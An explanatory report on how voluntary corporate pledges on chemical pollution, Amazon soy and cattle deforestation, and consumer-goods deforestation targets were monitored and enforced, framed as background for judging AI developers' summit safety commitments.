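# How voluntary corporate pledges on climate, deforestation and online platforms were enforced, and what that predicts for AI summit commitments

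## What counts as keeping a voluntary pledge

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company, alone or with others, that no law required at the time. American chemical makers were making such promises about pollution and plant safety by the end of the 1980s. Since 2006, companies in other industries have promised to stop buying crops from newly deforested land, to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, to limit disinformation and terrorist content online and, since 2023, to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems safely. Governments encourage many of these pledges and sometimes host the events where companies announce them. A company that breaks a pledge usually faces no fine, but it may face enforcement in a wider sense, meaning any penalty that buyers, peers, investors, the press, courts or regulators impose on it for breaking its word.

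The best-known pledges since 2006 are these:

| Date | Pledge | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Amazon Soy Moratorium | Soy traders in Brazil promised not to buy soy from Amazon land that farmers cleared after a set cut-off date. |
| 2010 | Consumer Goods Forum | Retailers and manufacturers promised to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020, which allows forest loss if equivalent forest grows elsewhere. |
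| From 2013 | Palm oil policies | Traders and buyers promised to refuse palm oil linked to deforestation, the draining of peatland or the exploitation of people. |
| Various years | Corporate emissions targets | Individual companies set themselves amounts and dates for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. |
| 2018 | EU disinformation code | Online platforms and advertising bodies promised to act against disinformation and to report on their progress. |
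| 2019 | Christchurch Call | Governments and online services promised to curb terrorist content after a gunman livestreamed his attack on New Zealand mosques. |
| From 2023 | AI summit commitments | AI developers made safety promises around a series of intergovernmental summits, chiefly those in Seoul (2024) and New Delhi (2026). |

Some of these promises are easy to judge in principle, such as a trader's promise not to buy soy from land cleared after the cut-off date. Others are so vague that an outsider must first decide what they mean. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 on. The text gave no test for whether a company had done enough. In one passage, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a promise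 that is hard to break. The researchers therefore divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

### Six outcomes

A company has *met* a pledge if it did what it promised by the date it named. It has *missed* the pledge if the date passes and the company, or someone else with good evidence, reports that it fell short. A pledge has *disappeared* if the date passes and the company never discloses the outcome. A company has *weakened* a pledge if it moves the deadline, lowers the number or narrows the scope while the promise formally stands, and has *withdrawn* it if it drops the promise openly or leaves the group. A pledge has been *absorbed into law* if a legislature or regulator makes the promised conduct compulsory.

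One pledge can pass through several of these categories. If a company moves a 2025 target to 2030 and then meets it, the pledge is weakened, and counting it as met would reward the company for postponing the deadline. Absorption into law is harder to score, since lawmakers may copy a pledge because it worked or because it clearly did not. Signatories sometimes expect this absorption from the start, as with the White House promises, which were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

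A pledge is hard to judge when a company publishes too little to show whether it kept it. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, 11 got zero for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, and a company may have security reasons for publishing little about its security. It would be wrong to record those 11 pledges as missed, or to give the companies the benefit of the doubt indefinitely.

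### Act, harm and cause

Whether companies kept a pledge is a separate question from whether the harm it targeted decreased. Even if every signatory keeps the pledge, the harm may continue elsewhere. For example, traders can refuse all soy from newly cleared land while farmers sell the same soy to other buyers. This is leakage, the movement of harm to places, suppliers or buyers that the pledge does not cover. The harm may also decrease for reasons unrelated to the pledge, such as lower crop prices or stricter policing.

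To work out whether the pledge caused the fall, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. They usually build one from similar companies or places outside the pledge, but often they cannot. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a review of 161 voluntary schemes by the RSPB, a British conservation charity, could not attribute the observed changes to the scheme itself in the vast majority of cases. Monitoring was too limited, and too many other things had changed at once.

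### Why companies pledge, and why they free-ride

Researchers have studied reputation more than any other motive, and companies share much of their reputation with the rest of their industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), call this an intangible commons because outsiders cannot easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so one firm's accident hurts all of them. They cite an older finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall. Nash, in a review of trade-association codes, observes that they have emerged in industries the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

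Companies have a more direct reason to sign, since some customers and investors favour those that do. Shared standards also help, because members learn from each other what works and worry less that a rival will undercut them if they spend money first.

Companies also sign pledges to forestall regulation, which can work even when the pledge is modest. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. Corporate action can also draw attention to a problem and raise support for a law, so the effect need not hold everywhere. If companies sign because they fear a law, and signing makes the law less likely, they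 lose part of their reason to comply soon after the announcement. Keeping the threat credible seems to help. In the RSPB review, 34% of schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation scored medium or high on everything the charity could assess, against 8% of the rest.

The same shared benefits lead to free riding, in which a company enjoys the better reputation or lighter regulation that other companies' efforts bring, without making the effort itself. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the difficulty arises because the harm from a firm's failure often falls on the whole industry rather than on that firm. Some free riders don't sign the pledge. Others sign and do little, and these may do more damage, because outsiders can learn nothing about a company from its membership in a pledge full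 of poor performers. Very large companies are a partial exception, because a firm the size of DuPont has such a large stake in the industry's reputation that it may find the effort worthwhile even if smaller firms do little.

### A condition for keeping a promise

On a simple account, a company keeps a pledge when

S < (p × F) + M

where S is the saving from breaking the pledge, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, F is the penalty that follows detection, and M is the benefit of membership that comes only to companies that keep their word. M is easy to overstate. A member that cheats may go on using the group's logo until someone exposes it, so the loss of the logo belongs in F.

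In an example with invented numbers, a grain trader would save $10 million a year by buying from newly cleared land. It would run a 20% risk of detection, after which customers would cancel contracts worth $30 million in profit. Honest membership earns it $2 million a year, say from a buyer who pays extra for traced shipments. Keeping the pledge is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 + 2, or $8 million, which is less than the trader would save by cheating, so it cheats. If better monitoring raises the risk of detection to 30%, keeping the pledge is worth $11 million and the trader keeps it. The trader switches when the risk passes (10 − 2) ÷ 30, or about 27%. If crop prices then rise and cheating saves $15 million, the trader breaks the pledge again, even though the monitoring and the penalty haven't changed.

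If the penalty F is zero, even good monitoring gives a company no reason to keep its pledge. The threat of a new law is a weaker penalty than it looks, because the law would also apply to companies that kept the pledge, and one company's breach changes the odds of legislation only slightly.

The condition assumes that a company decides by weighing gains against losses, which is a simplification. Managers may also come to believe in a code, feel embarrassed in front of other chief executives, or copy a cheaper process they saw at a members' workshop. The chemical industry has provided the classic test of whether such influences can get companies to keep their pledges without penalties.

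### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions firms had to perform, but each firm chose its own targets. Members assessed themselves once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

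King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that US law requires of factories, which covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then measured each facility's performance as the gap between its actual emissions and those they estimated for a facility of its size and line of business.

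Members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The second result is weaker than its reputation, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but could say with more confidence that they found no evidence of a benefit.

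Responsible Care also shows that firms can do what they pledged, and harm can fall, without clear evidence that the pledge caused the fall. Members adopted the codes, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Yet members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards non-members. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect, because it also changed how non-members behaved.

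One objection is self-selection, since the firms that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Part of their method relies on the traits of a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant may push the whole company to join, but should not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. (The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants.) They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee and found no reduction on average,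 with increases of 7–9% in only some specifications. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but the finding of no benefit has held up across different data and methods.

The same two economists found nearly the reverse for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year. Pairing each member plant with a similar non-member gives a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is again uncertain, but both estimates point to fewer accidents. The incentive condition offers a plausible explanation. An explosion is hard to hide and immediately costs the plant's owner money, whereas routine emissions in the 1990s drew little notice. Accidents also threatened the industry's shared reputation. Barnett and King found that the harm one firm's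 accident did to other chemical firms grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care existed, so the programme seems to have served its members' purposes quite well.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders responded to criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification, but the evidence so far indicates that this did not solve the problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation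 of accidents*, found none on accidents across 1,136 facilities. These results don't prove that certification had no effect, but they are what one would expect if auditors raised the chance of detection while the penalty stayed small.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association now calls itself, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison group, the 6% fall cannot show what the programme contributed.

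King and Lenox contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of US nuclear plant operators, which another scholar had judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute was backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders who can see what a firm does and have no stake in excusing it.

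### What a few famous cases can show

King and Lenox stress that Responsible Care is only one programme, and the pledges in the table are not a representative sample. People know them because large companies signed, campaigners kept watch and researchers could get data. That attention is a form of enforcement because it makes breaches more likely to be detected. A typical pledge that nobody follows up probably fares worse, and targets that have disappeared are the hardest to find afterwards. Spectacular failures also become famous, which biases the selection in the opposite direction. The cases also differ in the number of signatories, the precision of the promise and the presence of a regulator, among other things. Comparing them can therefore show that a means of enforcement has worked somewhere or was not enough, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

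Wider surveys are a partial check, and their results are discouraging. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes research on more than 30,000 firms in which those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants, though that may partly reflect which firms join. A review in Resources (2007) estimated that such programmes cut energy use or emissions by at most about 5%. Of the 161 schemes in the RSPB review, 82% did poorly on at least one of three measures: hitting targets, setting ambitious ones, and attracting participants. The charity campaigns for environmental regulation, though, and it could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three. The academic literature also concentrates on familiar programmes. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) pooled 103 studies, which covered only 23 programmes.

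## A purchasing ban with shared monitoring: the Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2024

Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, outsiders checked compliance every year, and a farm that broke the rule lost its main buyers. Responsible Care had neither feature in the 1990s. Researchers estimate that the pact cut deforestation by about a third on land suitable for soy. They also find that it worked only where satellite monitoring or a public land registry let traders trace violations.

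### How the pact arose

Annual forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon passed 27,000 km² in 2003–04, and soy farming was spreading quickly there. Mongabay's *Amazon soy moratorium* (2017) describes a protest on May Day 2004 at the port of Santarém, where the US grain trader Cargill had built a new terminal. Greenpeace joined the campaign, and its May 2006 report, *Eating up the Amazon*, linked Cargill and two other US traders, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation and accused supermarkets and fast-food chains of complicity.

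Greenpeace aimed the campaign at European consumers, and the companies that sold to them reacted first. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015), McDonald's, Walmart and other large companies decided to stop using soy from cleared Amazon forest, which put pressure on the traders. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) write in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk* that the campaign nearly set off a boycott of Amazon soy, especially in Europe.

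On 24 July 2006 two trade bodies, Abiove for vegetable oil companies and Anec for grain exporters, announced that their members would not buy soy from Amazon land cleared after that day. Together their members handled about 90% of the soy trade in the region. The ban was supposed to last two years, but the signatories renewed it every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

From the 2014/15 harvest, the signatories also moved the cut-off date to 22 July 2008, which Brazil's revised Forest Code of 2012 used as the dividing line between old and new farmland. The change exempted two years of clearing, so it weakened the pledge by the definitions used earlier. But it gave farmers and traders a single date to check, which the state also recognised.

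### How traders identify and block a farm

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies runs the pact. Its monitoring manual, *Monitoramento da Moratória da Soja por imagens de satélites* (2022), sets out the procedure, which the working group repeats for each harvest:

1. Analysts at Agrosatélite, a mapping company, map the soy fields in the Amazon biome (the forest region itself) and select the municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. In 2021/22 there were 116, with 98% of the region's soy. The analysts leave out indigenous lands, conservation areas and land-reform settlements, because the pact covers only private farms.
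2. They take the deforestation maps that Brazil's space research institute, INPE, publishes every year, and keep clearings of at least 25 hectares. Neighbouring clearings from different years count as one, so a farmer cannot stay under the threshold for long by clearing a little at a time.
3. They lay the clearings over the soy map and inspect each one by eye, using up to 20 satellite images. Older images, going back to 2000, help them to remove land that farmers cleared before the cut-off date.
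4. INPE audits the results independently.
5. The analysts match the offending fields to farm boundaries and draw up a list of farms and their owners.
6. Traders consult the list and neither buy from nor finance the farms on it.
7. Auditors check the traders' purchases every year, under the coordination of Imaflora, a Brazilian non-profit. The working group reviews both sets of results, and Abiove publishes reports on the monitoring.

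Farmers can appeal their listing. Some plant rice for a year or two on newly cleared land before switching to soy, which can confuse the analysts. Some forest had also grown back on land that a farmer first cleared long before 2008. Most appeals fail, according to the manual. A farmer can also leave the list by signing an undertaking that the working group approves.

The penalty covers all the soy on the farm, including soy from fields cleared decades ago. Abiove's *Autorizações de Supressão da Vegetação em áreas da Moratória da Soja 2023* (2025) reports that in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, 190,922 hectares of offending soy led traders to refuse the crop from 614,495 hectares in the 2022/23 harvest. Farmers therefore lost the signatories as buyers for about 3.2 hectares for every hectare that broke the rule. In the incentive condition, satellites raised the chance of detection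 p, and the whole-farm rule raised the penalty F.

The penalty is smaller if someone else will buy the crop. Rajão and colleagues report that blocked farmers often turn to cooperatives or smaller traders, usually at lower prices. They estimate that large multinational signatories handle about 60% of the region's soy. The two trade bodies represented 90% in 2006, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the trade bodies have other members too.

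### What happened to deforestation

The first widely cited evaluation, *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015), found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon in the two years before the pact came from clearing forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime, almost all of it on pasture and other land that was already open.

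Compliance slipped in later years but remained high. In the 2019/20 harvest, Abiove counted 110,000 hectares of soy on land cleared after 2008, out of 5.41 million hectares. By 2022/23 the figure was 250,000 hectares, only about 4% of the soy area that farmers had added since 2008. Some of the increase may come from land that farmers cleared for cattle and planted with soy years later.

These figures cannot show how much forest the pact saved. Farmers might have cleared less anyway, because soy prices fell in the late 2000s while the government was cracking down on clearing. They might also have kept clearing forest for cattle and planted soy on old pasture.

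Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, built the missing counterfactual. The pact applied only to soy and only in the Amazon biome, which gave them two comparisons. One was with the Cerrado, the savanna and woodland region next to the Amazon, where farmers also grow soy but the pact did not apply. The other was with Amazon forest where the soil or climate is wrong for soy. They tracked 279,360 forested points on a two-kilometre grid from 2002 to 2016 and calculated:

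effect = (change on soy land in the Amazon − change on soy land in the Cerrado) − (change on other land in the Amazon − change on other land in the Cerrado)

"Soy land" means forest on land suitable for soy, and each "change" is the change in the annual deforestation rate after 2006. The first bracket removes anything that affected soy farmers in both regions, such as world prices. The second removes anything that made the whole Amazon differ from the Cerrado, such as heavier policing.

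On land suitable for soy, the annual deforestation rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. On other land the gap was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between these two gaps is about 0.57 points. The full model, which fits all the data together, puts it at 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.32.

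Heilmayr and colleagues added the 0.66 points back to each year's observed deforestation rate to calculate how much forest would have remained in 2016 without the pact. They concluded that the pact had reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35% and saved 18,000 km² of forest in its first decade, with a range of about 9,000 to 27,000 km².

Simple before-and-after comparisons give a much larger effect. In the monitored municipalities, average deforestation fell 72%, from 10,629 km² a year in 2002–2008 to 2,997 km² in 2009–2021. *After the Moratorium* (Cruz 2025) presents this drop as evidence of the pact's benefits, but the comparison doesn't separate the pact's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

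Estimates for later years mostly reuse the 2020 result. *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, a 2026 manuscript by Rausch, Reis and colleagues, applies the same 0.66 points to the remaining forest. It projects that 1.6 million hectares of soy-suitable forest would be lost by 2035 if the pact continued and 3.0 million if it ended. This assumes that the pact was as effective in 2025 as it had been on average before 2017, but nobody has tested this. Two of the manuscript's authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which went to court to defend the pact. Much of the evidence on the pact's effect comes from one group of researchers at Wisconsin and their collaborators.

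### How much was the government's doing

Brazil's government was stepping up its own efforts against deforestation when the traders signed the moratorium. It began a federal action plan in 2004, created protected areas and indigenous reserves, raised penalties, and blacklisted the municipalities with the most clearing. The central bank restricted rural credit for farmers who broke forest rules. Amazon deforestation fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, a decline that began before the moratorium.

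Heilmayr and colleagues could partly separate the pact's effect from that of federal policy because the two covered different areas. The federal plan applied to the "Legal Amazon", an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado, while the pact covered only the Amazon forest biome. Deforestation fell across the whole administrative region after 2004, and it fell further after 2006 on soy-suitable land inside the biome. This extra decline remained after they controlled for the credit rules, the blacklist and public monitoring. They estimate that the pact accounts for about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land. They also cite earlier research that credited public policies with cutting Amazon deforestation by 54%.

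The pact also could not work without the state. In Mato Grosso and neighbouring Pará, Heilmayr and colleagues compared soy-suitable forest that the working group monitored with forest it did not. They also compared land in the public farm registry, which ties each piece of land to a named holder, with land outside it.

| Where the pact applied | Change in annual deforestation |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 percentage points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
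| Monitored only | −1.14 |
| Registered only | −1.15 |
| Both | −1.53 |

Registration had no detectable effect in places or years where the pact did not apply, and the threat of losing buyers had none where nobody could trace a violation to a farm. The incentive condition predicts this pattern, since p × F is zero when either term is zero. The pattern is also hard to explain if government policy alone produced the effect credited to the pact, because that policy applied in the unmonitored areas too.

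### Damage outside the rule

The Cerrado is the obvious place to look for leakage. Gibbs and colleagues found that 11–23% of each year's soy expansion there between 2007 and 2013 replaced native vegetation, while deforestation for soy almost stopped in the Amazon. In the eastern Cerrado, the newest farming frontier, the share was nearly 40%. The *Relatório de progresso do Soft Commodities Forum* (2022), from the global business association WBCSD, cites an estimate that farmers cleared 880,000 hectares of the Cerrado for soy between 2014 and 2021. In early 2024, the campaign group Mighty Earth (2024) and its research partner counted 25,207 hectares of soy-linked clearing alerts in the Cerrado in four months, compared with 8,782 in the Amazon.

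The pact left a great deal of damage untouched, but that does not mean it pushed damage into areas it did not cover. If farmers had moved across the boundary to escape the ban, clearing should have risen most on soy land close to the boundary, but Heilmayr and colleagues found no such rise. Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado also fared no worse after 2006 than unsuitable land. The study could not rule out displacement over longer distances, for example through world soy prices, so its result applies only to the Amazon and its surroundings, not to global deforestation.

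A more direct gap was that traders blocked a farm only if soy grew on the newly cleared land, so a farmer who cleared forest for cattle or maize could go on selling soy from the next field. In Mato Grosso, Gibbs and colleagues identified at least 627 soy farms that cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking its rule. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Farms touting deforestation-free soya still tearing down the Amazon* (2022) found more than 80 km² of such clearing between 2009 and 2019 in a single municipality, Gaúcha do Norte. Cargill, which had exported soy from there, replied that it had upheld the moratorium since 2006, which could be true because the moratorium did not prohibit this kind of clearing.

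The moratorium doesn't seem to have increased deforestation for other uses or in other places. Heilmayr and colleagues compared soy farms in the Amazon with those in the Cerrado and found no significant increase in clearing for other uses. They also checked whether soy was replacing pasture and pushing ranchers to clear forest elsewhere, and found no significant increase in the regions they studied. One reason may be that land cleared after the cut-off date could never be used to grow soy for the main traders, so speculators had less to gain from clearing it.

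### Why the same idea worked less well for cattle

The soy pact became a model for agreements on Amazon cattle, as Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) notes. From 2009, large meatpackers promised to stop buying from ranches with new deforestation. Cattle are harder to monitor than soy, which satellites can photograph growing on deforested land, because they move between ranches. A calf may be born on one ranch, grow up on a second and spend its last months on a third, and the meatpackers generally checked only the ranch that sold them the animal. A rancher with newly cleared land could therefore sell young cattle to a compliant neighbour, who sold them on to the slaughterhouse.

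A soy farmer can also pass off a blocked harvest as a neighbour's. But soy usually passes through fewer owners before it reaches the buyer, and the list already names the farm where the crop grew. For cattle, the chance of detection stayed low for every ranch except the last to own the animal.

### The farmers' objection

Brazilian law requires farmers in the Amazon forest to keep 80% of their land as native vegetation and lets them clear the other 20% with a permit. The moratorium refused soy from newly cleared land even if the clearing was legal. Lucas Beber, president of the soy producers' association in Mato Grosso, told AP (*Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*) that the agreement overruled Brazilian law and singled out soy farmers. He said it served European demands even though Europe now took less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports.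 Aprosoja Brasil, the national producers' body, argued in its *Carta de Brasilia Soja Responsavel* (2022) that 84% of the Amazon biome remained preserved and that soy was not a significant cause of deforestation there.

The traders' main reply was that very few blocked farms had acted legally. Of the 2,168 blocked farms in the Abiove study, 77.5% had no clearing permit for any of the offending soy area, and only 2.3% had permits for all of it. Another 18.3% had permits for between 75% and just under 100% of the area, and small mismatches between two sets of maps might account for some of those gaps. Mano's 2025 report for Reuters that almost 98% of the blocked farms in Mato Grosso had cleared land illegally is therefore too strong a reading of the study. The farmers' complaint may be largely right for about a fifth of the blocked farms, or for fewer, because Abiove did not check whether the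 permits came before the clearing.

The same study found that IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, had not embargoed the offending land on 73.2% of the farms. If most of the clearing was illegal, the traders were often boycotting farms that the agency had not penalised.

A second reply, from Rausch and colleagues, is that the extra strictness cost existing soy farmers little. They estimate that the pact still excluded about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land that farmers had legally cleared since 2008, but less than 20,000 of those hectares were on farms that grew soy. Soy growers also had 1.7 million hectares of eligible land on their own farms. Average soy prices in the Amazon tracked those in the nearby Cerrado throughout, although an average could hide losses for blocked farmers and gains for the rest. The cost looks larger for landowners who hoped to expand, since the same researchers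 estimate that owners could still legally clear 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable Amazon forest.

There was also a practical reason to ignore permits. Satellites can show that forest has been cleared, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether a farm complies with the Forest Code, which lets owners make up for some old illegal clearing by paying for forest elsewhere. Gibbs and colleagues argue that banning all new clearing made the rule enforceable.

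None of this answers the farmers' objection in principle that a group of buyers had imposed a rule on them that no legislature had passed. Farmers also had little say in how the rule was applied. According to *Audiência Pública sobre a Moratória da Soja* (2024), from the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, producers were still asking for seats in the working group in May 2024. The traders supported the request. They also offered to refuse only soy from the cleared field if the clearing was legal, and to keep the whole-farm ban if it was illegal. In exchange, they wanted state legislators to pause their bills against the pact.

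### Why it lasted nearly 20 years

Gibbs and colleagues say the pact succeeded partly because a few companies bought most of the soy and financed the farmers who grew it. Because the agreement covered 90% of the trade, a signatory had less reason to fear that a rival would undercut it with cheap soy from cleared land.

Traders also gave up little business by complying. In 2014, the Amazon had more than six times as much eligible cleared land suitable for soy as farmers were using, so the industry could grow without clearing forest. Soy area in the biome more than tripled between 2007/08 and 2019/20. Signatories may even have gained from the pact. Rausch and colleagues found that the number of signatories buying in a typical Amazon municipality rose over the years, while the number of other traders stayed roughly flat. They suggest that the pact helped signatories keep customers with stricter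 standards.

The system was cheaper to run because the government already produced the deforestation maps and was building the farm registry. Environmental groups belonged to the working group and could see the results, so a trader that cheated risked reviving the campaign of 2006. The industry had planned to let the pact expire in May 2016, arguing that public enforcement would be strong enough by then, but it extended the pact instead.

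The pact also lasted partly because most of its direct cost fell on farmers, who had never signed it, rather than on the traders who had. Companies could keep the pledge easily as long as farmers had no way to impose costs on them in return. In January 2026 the main traders announced their exit, after Mato Grosso had ended tax benefits for companies that took part.

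## A shared deadline without a delivery system: the Consumer Goods Forum's 2020 target

The soy traders promised to refuse one crop from newly cleared land in one region. In 2010, the Consumer Goods Forum, a trade association of companies closer to the consumer, made a much wider promise but built very little to carry it out. It then had about 400 members, including Walmart, Unilever and Carrefour, with combined revenue of more than $2.8 trillion, according to Mongabay's *Consumer goods industry announces goal of zero deforestation in Cancun* (2010). At that year's UN climate summit in Cancún, the Forum's board set a goal of zero net deforestation by 2020 in soy, palm oil, beef, and paper and pulp. The members missed the goal, and the Forum could not measure by how much.

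### What the resolution left open

The Consumer Goods Forum's board pledged to "mobilise resources within our respective businesses to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020", and the Forum repeated this wording when it reaffirmed the goal in 2014. Taken literally, the pledge only required a company to put some effort into an outcome that also depended on farmers, governments and every other buyer, so a company that did very little could still claim to have helped.

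It was unclear which companies had promised anything. In a letter to Greenpeace, the Consumer Goods Forum (2013) wrote that the board had agreed the resolution on behalf of the membership, and described its own role as encouraging members to act. It said that more than 70% of the relevant companies on its 50-member board had dated public targets, but it gave no figure for the rest. A Reuters story in Business Recorder (2019) lists Coca-Cola as a member that did not make the pledge. Yet Muhtar Kent, Coca-Cola's chief executive at the time, spoke for the board as co-chair in the Consumer Goods Forum's original press release, *Retailers and manufacturers to halt deforestation practices and phase out climate-damaging refrigerants*.

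The word "net" caused further problems. The Forum endorsed the conservation group WWF's definition, as Rothrock and Weatherer note in *Targeting Zero Deforestation* (2019). But suppose a palm oil grower clears 1,000 hectares of old forest in Borneo, and one of its customers pays for 1,000 hectares of new trees in Kenya. The resolution had no rule for deciding whether the distant planting counts, or how to divide the cleared land among everyone who buys from that grower. It also had no baseline year from which to count losses and gains. The soy traders had avoided most of these problems with their cut-off date.

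The board also promised action plans, but Trellis' *CPG firms set zero net deforestation goal COP16* noted that members had none when they announced the goal. The Forum later published a how-to guide and guidelines for buying paper. In 2012 it founded the Tropical Forest Alliance with the US government to bring together companies, governments and campaign groups. The Forum did not give individual companies tasks or require them all to report the same figures. The resolution named no monitor and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

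### What outsiders found in 2019

The Forum told Reuters that hundreds of companies had made zero-deforestation pledges for 2020. Rothrock and Weatherer, working for the US non-profit Forest Trends, tracked 865 companies chosen for their size, their impact or the likelihood that they had commitments. They found only 72 that had promised zero or zero net deforestation for even one commodity. Of those, 21 reported progress in figures, and none had set an interim milestone. Companies with other kinds of pledge, such as a promise to buy certified goods, were twice as likely to report progress. Rothrock and Weatherer suggest this is because certification schemes supply ready-made definitions and tracking systems.

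In November 2019, CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies for investors, published *No wood for the trees* (Lam, Amadi and Clarke, 2019), a study of 22 of the largest food, household goods and fast-food companies. It concluded that the industry would miss the 2020 target. None of the companies could trace all its palm oil and cattle back to the plantation or farm. Only three had reached 100% certified palm oil, and one had done so for timber, according to CDP's press release (We Mean Business Coalition, 2019).

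CDP also ranked the companies, but the ranking is a poor guide to who kept the pledge because it measured business risk for investors. It gave 25% of the weight to commercial opportunities such as plant-based food and 10% to physical hazards such as flooding. Nestlé came second even though it had not answered CDP's forests questionnaire that year.

In 2018 and 2019, Greenpeace asked 66 companies to name their suppliers of cattle, cocoa, dairy, palm oil, paper and soy. Mongabay (2019) reports that 19 gave details of their palm oil suppliers and nine gave details for cocoa, packaging or soy. Most of these were direct suppliers, so the farms remained unknown. No company could show that it tracked the soy fed to the animals that supplied its meat and dairy, although about 90% of soy goes into feed.

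The low response is better evidence about transparency than about deforestation, because a company that withholds a supplier list may have something to hide or may just not want to help a campaign group. The campaign's headline number is even weaker evidence, because it covers forest loss in general, not loss on the land used to produce what members bought. Greenpeace UK's *50 million hectares destroyed as companies disregard zero deforestation pledge* (2019) extended the 2010–15 loss rate of roughly 5 million hectares a year to the end of 2019. The Consumer Goods Forum (2019) replied that its industry bought only a small fraction of the commodities grown in tropical forests. In the same reply, it described the goal as "100% sustainable sourcing", which is different from zero net deforestation and easier to measure.

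Global Canopy, a British non-profit, scores the 500 companies and financial institutions with the most influence over forest-risk supply chains, using their published policies and reports. In *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019), it counted 74 Forum members among them and concluded that the Forum would miss its 2020 target. According to FoodNavigator's *Mars corrects record on Forest 500 report* (2020), the next annual assessment found that 157 companies, not all of them Forum members, had promised to remove deforestation by 2020 or earlier. Since 2018, seven had dropped the promise and 18 had kept it but deleted the date, so about one in six had withdrawn or weakened its pledge. Mars disputed its entry and denied dropping its soy and palm oil commitments.

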